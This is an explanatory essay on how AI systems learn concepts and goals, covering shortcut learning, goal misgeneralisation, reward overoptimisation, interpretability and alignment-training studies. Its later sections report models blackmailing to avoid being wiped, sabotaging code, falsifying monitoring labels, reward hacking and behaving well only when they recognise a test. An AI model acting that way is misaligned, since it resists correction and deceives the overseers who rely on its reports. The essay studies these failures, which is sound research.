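A distribution shift is a change between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it later meets. Classifiers often fail after such a shift because of shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that accompanies the right answer in training but not elsewhere. The classifier that identified horses by a watermark had learned a shortcut. Researchers have studied the problem with tests such as Waterbirds, from 2020, in which a classifier has to tell land birds from waterbirds after training mostly on photographs of land birds on land and waterbirds on water.

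Language models also learn shortcuts. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained only on positive restaurant reviews that mention ambiance and negative ones that don't. The model learned to predict a positive opinion when "ambiance" appeared. Testing it on more reviews selected in the same way would not have revealed this, so the researchers tested it on 4,279 reviews that break the pattern.

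Misleading correlations can fool even models that have seen a large share of the internet's pictures. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 124 such correlations found in realistic pictures. Even the best models of the time often relied on them. Further training on artificial examples helped the models with misleading correlations they had not seen before, which suggests that a model can learn to look at more of the scene, but it also made their overall performance worse.

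*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested 18 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and argues that accuracy is a bad measure of how much a model relies on the background. Getting a picture wrong because of the background lowers a model's accuracy just as much as confusing two similar kinds of animal. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of both sorts, but we could not tell from their accuracy alone which sort remained.

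### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the system had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
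| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. When it finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for a second, as designed, in case of a false alarm. The operator who should have taken over was streaming a television show.

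Two official documents differ on why the system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. NTSB's earlier *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the failure to her crossing away from a crosswalk. The final report, which is more careful, says the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and it lists the failure to classify her as a separate problem. If the earlier report is right, the system's category was something like "person where pedestrians are supposed to be". If the final report is right, the category may have been reasonable, and she may have been hard to recognise at night beside a bicycle. The system would then have had a second fault, a mistaken assumption about what pedestrians do.

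Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block. The case was ordinary by human standards, but all that driving had not made the system safe in it. Once engineers knew about the problem, they could address it. Uber reported that software from later that year, run on the data from the crash, classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and would have begun braking soon afterwards. The new software also kept a record of where an object had been when its classification changed, which could protect people the system still failed to recognise.

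### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also learn a shortcut in what it pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It still picked up the coin slightly more often than an agent that ignored coins would by accident.

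This is goal misgeneralisation, which Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. The system's abilities carry over to new situations, but its goal does not carry over as its designers wanted. They distinguish this from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a badly chosen reward. The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent got it only for reaching the coin.

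When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Such variation can help designers who know which feature to vary. In CoinRun that feature was the coin's position, but someone training a robot to rescue humans might not think to include people in mascot costumes.

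In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. Nothing in the training favoured "line" over "yellow thing", so the agent's choice came from its inductive bias.

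Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents had one goal, while others had one goal and then another. Brown and Young then tested the agents in 276 new environments, each offering a different pair from a set of 24 objects, some with colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

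The agents' choices were mostly consistent, even though their training had never required them to choose between two objects. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90 per cent of the pairs they had set aside, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem, so designers can't rely on a simple rule about which feature an agent will learn to pursue.

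Agents with two successive goals kept some attraction to features of the first, even when the second goal did not share them. When the goals shared a feature, reversing their order could substantially change what an agent preferred. Brown and Young predicted much of this from the agents' training histories with a fairly simple model. Agents in mazes are very different from language models, but developers also train language models in several stages, and similar predictions for them would be very useful.

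One proposed remedy is to train the agent on the level where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies this approach, called minimax-regret training. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one CoinRun level out of 1,000. An agent that ignores coins loses at most 10 points in that level, or 0.01 points per level on average, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Minimax-regret training would correct it, because it focuses on the level where the agent loses up to 10 points. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive when ordinary training comes close to its objective but not when minimax-regret training does. In experiments, existing methods for minimax-regret training were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the minimax-regret policy. They also need a simulator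 that can produce the revealing level and a reward that is correct there, and designers would have to supply both for the concept "human".

### Happy faces

Aligned AI, the company where Stuart Armstrong works, turned the dispute about smiling faces into a test. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes HappyFaces, a collection of photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled photographs, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and the others always carry "SAD". A system trained on these could learn to classify them by expression or by word, and because both methods match the labels, the labels don't show which one its designers want.

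HappyFaces therefore requires the system to produce two classifiers. The system also gets unlabelled photographs, some of which show a smiling face marked "SAD" or an unsmiling one marked "HAPPY". From these it has to work out that the photographs can be classified in two ways, by the expression or by the word. A person can then choose between the classifiers by answering one question about a mixed photograph.

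The test is harder when few of the unlabelled photographs are mixed. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5 per cent when only a tenth were mixed. By comparison, two classifiers that both read the word would average 75 per cent on a balanced set of photographs, because one would always be right and the other would be right half the time. The company also compared its method with one that Lee and colleagues developed in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their method trains several classifiers to agree on the labelled examples and disagree on new ones, and it tends to work best when about half of the photographs are mixed.

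*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea further for cases where the training data leave completely open which concept is right. *CoinRun* (2023) had already applied the ACE algorithm to the coin game, and it describes success in one test environment as a good start.

This approach starts from Yudkowsky's point that examples don't settle which concept is meant, and tries to show designers the choice before it matters. For a human detector, it might produce one classifier that accepts mannequins and another that rejects them, and the designers would then choose between them. But it can only separate two features if some of the unlabelled data has one without the other. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that such methods are very sensitive to which unlabelled data they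 get. If no photograph shows anything like an emulated brain, the designers won't be asked whether one counts as human. Commenters on HappyFaces also noted that the task is partly to sort pictures into four groups, which is easier for someone who already knows there are two features to find.

A classifier that has learned a shortcut may not be unsure when it should be, which weakens the simpler plan of having it ask whenever it is unsure. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier whose training examples have two features that usually go together. Where the features conflict, the classifier is confident and wrong, so it doesn't ask about those cases. It asks about others that it already classifies correctly and learns little from the answers. By the same reasoning, a robot that had learned to recognise people by their clothes might ask about a coat on a hook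 and never about someone in a swimming pool.

### When something looks for the mistakes

All these failures involve cases that someone happened to meet or chose to test. Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered to make a classifier fail. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues took a photograph that a network classified as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. They used the network's weights to work out how to change each pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. The network then classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Random changes of the same size would be very unlikely to have this effect, so such errors can go unnoticed in ordinary use even when they are easy to find deliberately.

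In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that help to classify ordinary images but that people do not notice or use. If so, some of a classifier's accuracy may come from the same patterns that make it easy to fool.

A made-up example shows how a detector can pass a test and still fail when a system searches for the highest score. Suppose the detector accepts every real human and wrongly accepts one non-human figure in a million. In a test with 10,000 non-human figures, it has a 99 per cent chance of making no mistakes. A system then searches through a million humans and a billion other figures, and the detector accepts all the humans and about 1,000 of the others. Suppose 1 per cent of these false humans, or ten figures, score higher than any real human. A system that picks the highest-scoring figure will then pick a non-human, even though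 about 99.9 per cent of the accepted figures are human.

| How the system chooses | Chance that it picks one of the ten |
|---|---|
| At random from everything the detector accepts | 0.001 per cent |
| The highest score among 1,000 accepted figures | 1 per cent |
| The highest score among 100,000 accepted figures | 65 per cent |
| The highest score of all | 100 per cent |

The detector is equally accurate whether the system chooses at random or takes the ten highest scores. A random choice will be a false human of any kind only about once in 1,000 times, but the ten highest scores will all belong to false humans.

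The example depends heavily on those ten figures. If no false human outscored the real ones, choosing the highest score would be safe, even though the detector would still have made 1,000 mistakes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about imperfect measures in general. A measure that is wrong by the same amount for everything still ranks everything correctly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors are concentrated among the things that optimisation favours, which an ordinary accuracy test does not measure.

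### The "faciest possible thing"

Katja Grace's 2022 essay "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" compares learning human values to learning human faces. Programs can now generate very convincing faces, though people might once have expected a machine to leave out something important about them. Nate Soares objected that the results would look different if someone asked such a system for the "faciest possible thing".

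One commenter took this to mean the most typical face that a generator can produce. With some generators, you can easily find that face by setting to zero the random numbers that normally vary the picture. The commenter did this with StyleGAN2, a face generator, and got an ordinary human face.

Soares's defenders replied that this was the wrong test, because an AI pursuing a goal looks for whatever scores highest, and that requires a classifier rather than a generator. They expected the image with the highest face score to be at least as strange as the pictures from DeepDream, a 2015 program that altered images to strengthen a network's response to them. One defender compared this to writing a very good essay, which requires being able to tell how good an essay is, not just being able to produce typical ones.

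His critics answered that nobody makes good pictures by maximising a classifier's score. Modern image generators combine a model of what pictures are like with a signal about what the user wants. An AI could plan in the same way, using a model of realistic futures and favouring the good ones, without ever searching for the future with the highest score.

One commenter replied that staying close to what is typical works for faces because faces are common in the training pictures. The commenter predicted that if a face classifier guided a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces, the generator would produce nightmarish faces or none at all. The commenter also argued that most futures worth having are unlike anything in the past, so an AI that stayed close to the familiar could not reach them. A critic thought that the AI could learn to plan for unfamiliar futures by training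 on its own results, and pointed out that people do this without much difficulty.

Both sides are right about the systems they have in mind. The ordinary face is good evidence that a network can learn what faces are typically like, which was most of what Grace had to show for the comparison to hold. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a system maximises a classifier's score. But it isn't obvious that a useful AI has to do that, and one commenter doubted that safety requires a classifier that no optimiser can fool.

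### Training against an imperfect judge

Developers of language models have run a milder version of this experiment for years. They collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model has much the same role as Hibbard's recogniser of happiness.

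In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured the results using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, who would otherwise have had to judge a vast number of answers. They trained other reward models to imitate the gold model. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rose with the square root of K, a measure of how far the language model had moved from its starting point, so doubling the early improvement took about four times as much movement. After a certain point, the gold score fell, although the aim of the training had not changed. People might have judged the later answers differently from the gold model.

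More recent experiments have found the same pattern with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), language models learned to answer medical questions from a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain. At first, both the rubric score and a separate gold score rose. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment with science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

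A legal model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) did even worse. After training, it got 141 of 320 test questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, and its score for looking like a lawyer had risen from 0.84 to 0.98. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its accuracy on a smaller set of questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent while its reward went up.

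Such declines are not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on what can happen when a system chooses among many answers. Quality may keep improving, improve and then decline, decline at once, or decline and then improve. The outcome depends on how the measure's errors are related to its scores, as it did for the ten false humans.

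Developers can also keep correcting the classifier. A commenter in the discussion of faces predicted that a face generator would produce strange faces if it kept training after the network that judges its pictures had stopped. Training both together might prevent this, and Hibbard's later design, whose recogniser keeps learning from people, has a similar advantage over his first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on new human judgements slows the decline, but that each round helps less than the one before. Retraining relies on people's judgement, and a system that searches hard enough may find things that fool both them and the reward model.

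### Which systems search

Hibbard's 2001 machine belongs in the last row of the table, since it would use all its intelligence to get the most reward from a fixed recogniser. A language model that writes the sort of plan a person would write is close to the first row. Today's assistants and agents are between the two, because their training combines imitation with reward, often with a penalty for moving too far from the model that imitation produced. The more of an agent's ability comes from reward rather than from imitation, the more it matters where the reward's errors lie.

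Using the classifier only to approve or reject plans works if the plans come from a system that is not optimising for approval, because no plan gets extra credit for a higher score. But if a planner keeps revising a plan until the classifier approves it, the planner is again searching for the classifier's mistakes, and any of the 1,000 false humans would get a plan approved.

The robot in the burning department store does almost no searching, because it only chooses among the people and mannequins already there. The main risk is therefore that it will meet a kind of case its training did not cover. Designers can reduce that risk by varying the training cases and testing the robot in unusual conditions. A system that could manufacture figures to satisfy the same goal would be much more dangerous, even with the same detector.

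An experiment could settle much of the dispute about searching. Researchers would take several detectors of human figures, varying in accuracy, and have a program design figures to get the highest score from each. They would then repeat this with searches a thousand and a million times as large. Each time, people would judge whether the ten highest-scoring figures were human. If the best detectors' top choices were still human even in the largest search, Hibbard would have been right to expect that a sufficiently accurate recogniser could serve as a goal, at least for visible things. If every detector eventually failed, and the more accurate ones only failed later, designers would need to limit the search as well as improve the detector. Results with reward models make the second outcome more likely, but most of them come from models that score written answers, and recognising human figures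 is an easier task.

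## Whether the AI's goals use the concept it has

Suppose a detector passes that experiment, and even the largest search finds only real humans. An AI with such a detector would correctly identify humans, but it might still base its choices on something else. For example, a rescue robot could recognise every person in a building but carry out only those whose rescue its supervisors will notice.

### A genie that understands the wish

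A well-known slogan in AI alignment is that "the genie knows but doesn't care." Rob Bensinger, who later worked at MIRI, argued for it in 2013 by explaining that a superintelligence could understand a wish perfectly and have no goal of granting it. In his example, someone summons a superintelligence, wishes for it to fulfil their values, and gets a disaster. The wisher, forgetting this possibility, thinks the disaster is impossible because the superintelligence is smart enough to understand the wish and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built it to hate people.

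Bensinger agrees with a common objection to this story, that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant. People often read the story as one about a genie that follows orders too literally, but his genie does not follow the wish at all. It pursues the objective its programmers gave it, which differs from the one they intended, and learning what they intended does not change that objective. Nick Bostrom makes the same point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI whose final goal is to make people happy may understand that its programmers did not mean it to keep everyone permanently drugged, but its goal is still to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

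Loosemore has a better objection. He finds it incredible that a machine could outwit all of humanity and yet think it was making people happy by doing something they all object to. A mind with such a gap in its reasoning would presumably have others, which people could exploit when they tried to switch it off. This makes it less plausible that a machine would try to do what people asked and get it badly wrong. But a machine like Hibbard's, whose objective is a high score from a happiness detector, can predict the objections accurately and treat them as an obstacle.

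Bensinger also considers telling an early, simple AI to adopt good goals once it is intelligent enough to know what they are. The programmers would have to write that instruction in code and include a test for recognising good goals. If the test were slightly wrong, the AI would grow into a system that could see the error but had no reason to correct it. So understanding alone does not produce the right goal. The likelihood of a wrong goal depends on how the AI gets its goals, which the argument leaves open.

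### The alien who understands happiness

Wentworth's pointers problem is how to match what people value to something in an AI's model of the world. It is easy to confuse with the genie's indifference. In the discussion of Wentworth's account, the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagined someone talking to an alien about happiness until they agree on exactly what the word refers to. The alien still doesn't care whether humans are happy. Ngo thought this was a very different problem from that of a child who believes in ghosts and so has values that refer to something that doesn't exist.

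He added that what it takes to give an alien a human value depends on the alien. One might obey any command it understood, so a precise English phrase would be enough. Another might need rewards for the right behaviour, or brain surgery. A stubborn species might need thousands of years of selective breeding. Wentworth replied that in each case people face the same task of making sure that the phrase, the rewards or the neurons pick out what they want and nothing else. He does not count getting the alien to act on a correct specification as part of the pointers problem.

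By Wentworth's standard, designers who know that an AI has a good concept of humans have not finished even the first task. They know that the AI contains a suitable target, but they still have to identify it.

Another commenter asked whether the rewards need to be so exact. The human reward system presumably does not fully specify people's values, and people acquire values anyway. Wentworth answered that designers must at least know which values they want the AI to have. That seems right, but it does not follow that the reward has to match those values perfectly. An imprecise reward might sometimes produce the right goal, just as a correct reward produced the wrong one in CoinRun.

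### Goals before understanding, and after

Bensinger's programmers write the AI's objective before the AI understands anything about people. Early researchers expected this order because they thought an AI might improve itself so quickly that by the time it understood people, nobody could safely change its goals. Its designers would therefore have to install the goals first, and those goals could not draw on concepts the AI did not yet have. Hibbard's 2001 machine, with its hard-wired recogniser of happiness, fits this pattern.

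Alignment researcher Seth Herd examines this timing argument in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*. He starts from a 2023 debate in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed an AI that is asked to fix climate change and does so by eliminating humans. She called it a fallacy to think a machine could be smarter than people in every respect and still not understand why they had made the request. Herd answers that an AI can understand a request without having the goal of fulfilling it. But he thinks Mitchell's intuition is partly right, because designers no longer have to set an AI's goals before it has that understanding.

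Deep networks have so far learned at a fairly predictable pace, so developers can stop training when a network knows a good deal about people but is not yet capable enough to resist them, and give it goals then. Language models already get most of their understanding from human text before anyone trains them to be helpful, which is why Barnett could consult GPT-4 about human values. In *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, Herd describes the general method of letting a network learn all kinds of representations and then selecting which should serve as its goals.

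There are several ways to select which of an AI's concepts its goals use. People can rate a model's answers, and the model will generalise from a limited number of ratings because it already has concepts that fit them. Designers can write a goal in plain language into an agent's instructions. The researcher Steve Byrnes has proposed getting a network to think about human flourishing, seeing which units become active, and connecting those units to the part of the system that evaluates plans.

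Ratings select a concept only indirectly, and Herd has acknowledged that the resulting goal could be something like doing what people like in these situations. A written goal names the concept, but the agent will pursue it according to its own understanding, which may be wrong. Byrnes's method acts on the concept itself, but only if the active units represent human flourishing rather than something else the request activated. Herd expects the result to be a loose alignment at best, and leaves open whether it would last through further learning.

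The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that human concepts are more likely to shape an AI's motives if the AI has them early in training. Evolution could not have given people a direct motive to spread their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept of spreading genes. Language models have a concept of honesty from very early on, so developers can aim the models' motives directly at honesty.

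This is a good reply to the timing argument, but learning concepts early also creates a problem. By the time the ratings begin, a model that has the concept of honesty also has a concept of its raters and what they approve of. Rewarding it for honest answers could strengthen a tendency to be honest or a tendency to write what raters approve of.

### Information and use

The ratings do not show which tendency they have strengthened, so researchers also study what happens inside the network. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that theories of mental content mostly rely on one or both of two principles. According to the information principle, which concerns a state's causes, a state represents humans if it correlates with humans under the relevant conditions. According to the use principle, which concerns a state's effects, it represents humans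 if it drives processing and behaviour directed at humans. A classifier's test score measures only the correlation that the information principle requires.

Chalmers thinks that the information a state carries explains what it represents well in perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that the way a state is used leaves many contents indeterminate. Philosophers increasingly appeal to both. Jacqueline Harding, who has applied these ideas to language models, also requires that a state be able to misrepresent, a requirement that Dretske's first theory did not meet.

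Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein have proposed four conditions for a state to count as something like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Suppose a robot represents that there is a person behind a door. It should usually be right about such things, and it should not also represent the room behind the door as empty. It should represent people in much the same way whether they are behind doors or under coats, and it should act on the representation.

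Researchers might find a state that meets all these conditions and still learn little about the robot's goals. Chalmers points out that the concepts of killing and of humans could be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Even when researchers know the whole proposition, they need to know whether the system believes it, has it as a goal, or is only supposing it.

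### Reading and rewriting an Othello board

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the moves of Othello, a game in which players put black and white pieces on a board. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to work out from the network's internal activity which pieces were on which squares. One probe could detect, for example, whether square e4 held a black piece.

This showed that the network carried information about the board, but not that the network used it to choose moves, since a network's activity correlates with many things. A probe might find the colour of someone's coat in a rescue robot's internal activity even if the colour never affected what the robot did.

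The researchers therefore changed the activity so that it corresponded to a white piece on e4 instead of a black one. The network then made moves that suited the altered board and not the real one. This is much better evidence that the network represents the board, because the representation affects its choices and can also be wrong.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, later found that the network represents a piece most simply as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The original probes, which classified pieces by colour, worked because colour follows from who owns the piece and whose turn it is. A probe for "human" might likewise succeed on a network with a different category, if that category and some other information were enough to work out who is human.

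Probes find only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activity with a very large set of units, using only a few at a time. Researchers then try to interpret the units. Chalmers describes one that Anthropic applied to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It had 34 million units, with about 100 active at any moment. Just under half seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did some of the interpreting.

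The pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge came from this work, and the effect of strengthening it is evidence that the model uses it. Another unit was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers remarks that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the unit may reflect a habit of the model rather than something it can think about. A unit that researchers label "honesty" could be ambiguous in the same way.

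Interventions can also show that a representation controls only part of what a model does. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when researchers gave an edited model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. Editing what a robot counts as human might similarly change its search plans but not its reports.

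### Two robots that both recognise people

An agent can use a concept without having a goal about it. A swindler regularly uses the concept of honesty without aiming to be honest. Similarly, two robots could know equally well whether there is a person under a pile of coats, even if one aims to rescue people and the other aims to win its supervisors' approval.

| Under the coats | What the supervisors will believe | Robot that aims to rescue people | Robot that aims at approval |
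|---|---|---|---|
| Person | There was a person | Goes back | Goes back |
| Person | There was nobody | Goes back | Moves on |
| Mannequin | There was a person | Moves on | Goes back |
| Mannequin | There was nobody | Moves on | Moves on |

The robots behave alike in the first and last rows, which probably cover most of what happens in training, when supervisors usually know who is in the building. If the supervisors were going to check, an intervention like the one on the Othello network would not distinguish the robots either. Changing "person" to "mannequin" inside either robot would make it move on, even the second, which uses its concept of a person to predict what the supervisors will think. To distinguish them, researchers would also have to change what each robot expects the supervisors to find out, which would change only the second robot's choice.

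A practical advantage of this test is that it doesn't require probing for goals directly. Chalmers observes that probes apply to belief-like states and do not obviously extend to goals. Researchers would need to find only two belief-like states, one about the figure and one about the supervisors, and could infer the goal from how the robot's choices depend on them. This inference relies on a principle Chalmers describes, roughly that a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring it about if the system's beliefs were true.

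### Insecure code

A network's behaviour can show, without any examination of its internals, that its concepts can affect what it does far from the training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to answer requests for code with programs that contained security flaws. The models then gave toxic answers to questions unrelated to code, and some generated text identifying themselves as Nazis. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

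*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. So learning to write flawed code was not enough to cause it. A likely explanation is that the models already grouped harmful code with other kinds of bad conduct, and that training on covertly harmful code made them more inclined to all of it. If so, something like a concept of bad behaviour influences what these models do.

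The same result could encourage designers, since training a model to be good in one respect might make it good in many. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to this hope in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call the result a minor positive update and think it means fairly weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected. But they give two reasons why it would not help much with a superintelligence.

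First, they doubt that what the models have learned is really goodness. It might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. They mention the older model Llama 2, which refused to explain how to gut a fish because it was not an "appropriate or ethical activity". They expect a bad outcome if a superintelligence pursued this version of goodness as hard as it could.

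Second, an AI can have a concept of goodness without that concept guiding its behavior. With light tuning, developers can make a language model profess either virtue or vice. ChatGPT would advise against encouraging people in a psychotic state, and then encourage them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the important question is what makes a model take on one character or another, and that nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue a chosen concept.

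Their first reason matters mainly for systems that search hard for the highest score. The second applies to models in use now, and Betley's experiment supports it quite well. The models' concept of bad behaviour presumably stayed much the same, but some narrow training was enough to change whether they behaved badly. Carlsmith complains, though, that pessimists tend to count AI systems' bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, without counting good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. Betley's experiment tested how training makes models worse, so it provides little evidence about how well training can make them better.

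### Advice about blackmail

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied that question at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They began with fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models sometimes behaved very badly. In one, a company is about to wipe the model, which has read emails revealing that the person handling the wipe is having an affair. A model that chose blackmail wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail". It went ahead because the wipe would stop it from serving American interests, the goal in its instructions. The model seems to have had the concept of blackmail and applied it correctly, but chose blackmail anyway.

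Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do the wrong thing in dilemmas similar to those in three tests of misconduct. This reduced its rate of misconduct across the tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then had a model write new examples under extra instructions, such as to be open about its reasoning and respect human decisions, and removed the instructions before training. In these examples, the AI more often discussed its values and the ethics of the choice. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set reduced it to about 1 per cent.

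A set of conversations one twenty-eighth as large produced about the same result. In these, a user rather than the AI faced a dilemma, and the AI gave advice. The result depended mostly on the quality of that advice. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent.

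This is some of the best evidence that training can strengthen a concept's influence on behaviour. A model that advises a user against blackmail is not itself refusing to blackmail anyone, so it could not have learned the right action by copying examples of it. It must have applied something it learned from judging other people's choices to its own. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests.

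What it carried over is less clear. It may have connected its existing concept of wrongdoing with its own choices, or it may have learned to play a more conscientious character. Some of the findings favour the second explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about the constitution also answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think", and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The difference might not matter for a robot that always plays the same character, but a goal is not very secure if it belongs to a character that depends on a name.

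### How far the training carries

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. A large, well-made set of these documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

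OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Midtraining is an extra round of training on documents before a model learns to reason and interact with users. Documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after reasoning training. On more realistic tests of chatbots and agents, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI.

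The two results may be compatible. Anthropic's later training used situations chosen to teach harmlessness, which could have kept the earlier lessons in place. Reasoning training gives a model little occasion to use those lessons. The documents and models also differed. OpenAI presents its findings as early negative results and remains hopeful about other versions of the method.

More specific repairs have generalized well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that nobody checked whether the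 improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Becoming less deceptive in new tests of deception is also a narrower achievement than having a goal of honesty.

It is hard to inspect a model's training data and predict what the model will learn. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that a version of Google's Gemini had acquired by learning from another model's answers. One was a willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of questions, removing the questions from the training data left the trait in place, but keeping them and replacing the answers with a different model's eliminated it. They do not know exactly what in the data transmits such traits. Designers who delete every example of a robot ignoring a person could have the same difficulty.

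By the end of 2026, Anthropic's own researchers were reporting that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). In July 2026, Anthropic had published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI. These models could presumably have recognised fraud if someone had described it to them. Together with the results on advice, this suggests that training can increase a concept's influence on a model's choices, but that developers cannot yet rely on that influence in situations unlike the training.

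### When a model recognises the test

A model can also score perfectly on a test of behaviour for reasons unrelated to its goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's misalignment tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda explains that the model had realised it was being tested. The model had also trained on dilemmas much like those in the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on.

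If the robot recognised a test, it would spoil the comparison in the table, because it would expect the supervisors to find out about everything. Reading its written reasoning might not help. Chalmers cites evidence that models' stated reasons are often inaccurate, and Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. This makes it more important to read and alter what a model represents internally. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its processing, including intermediate conclusions it uses in its reasoning.

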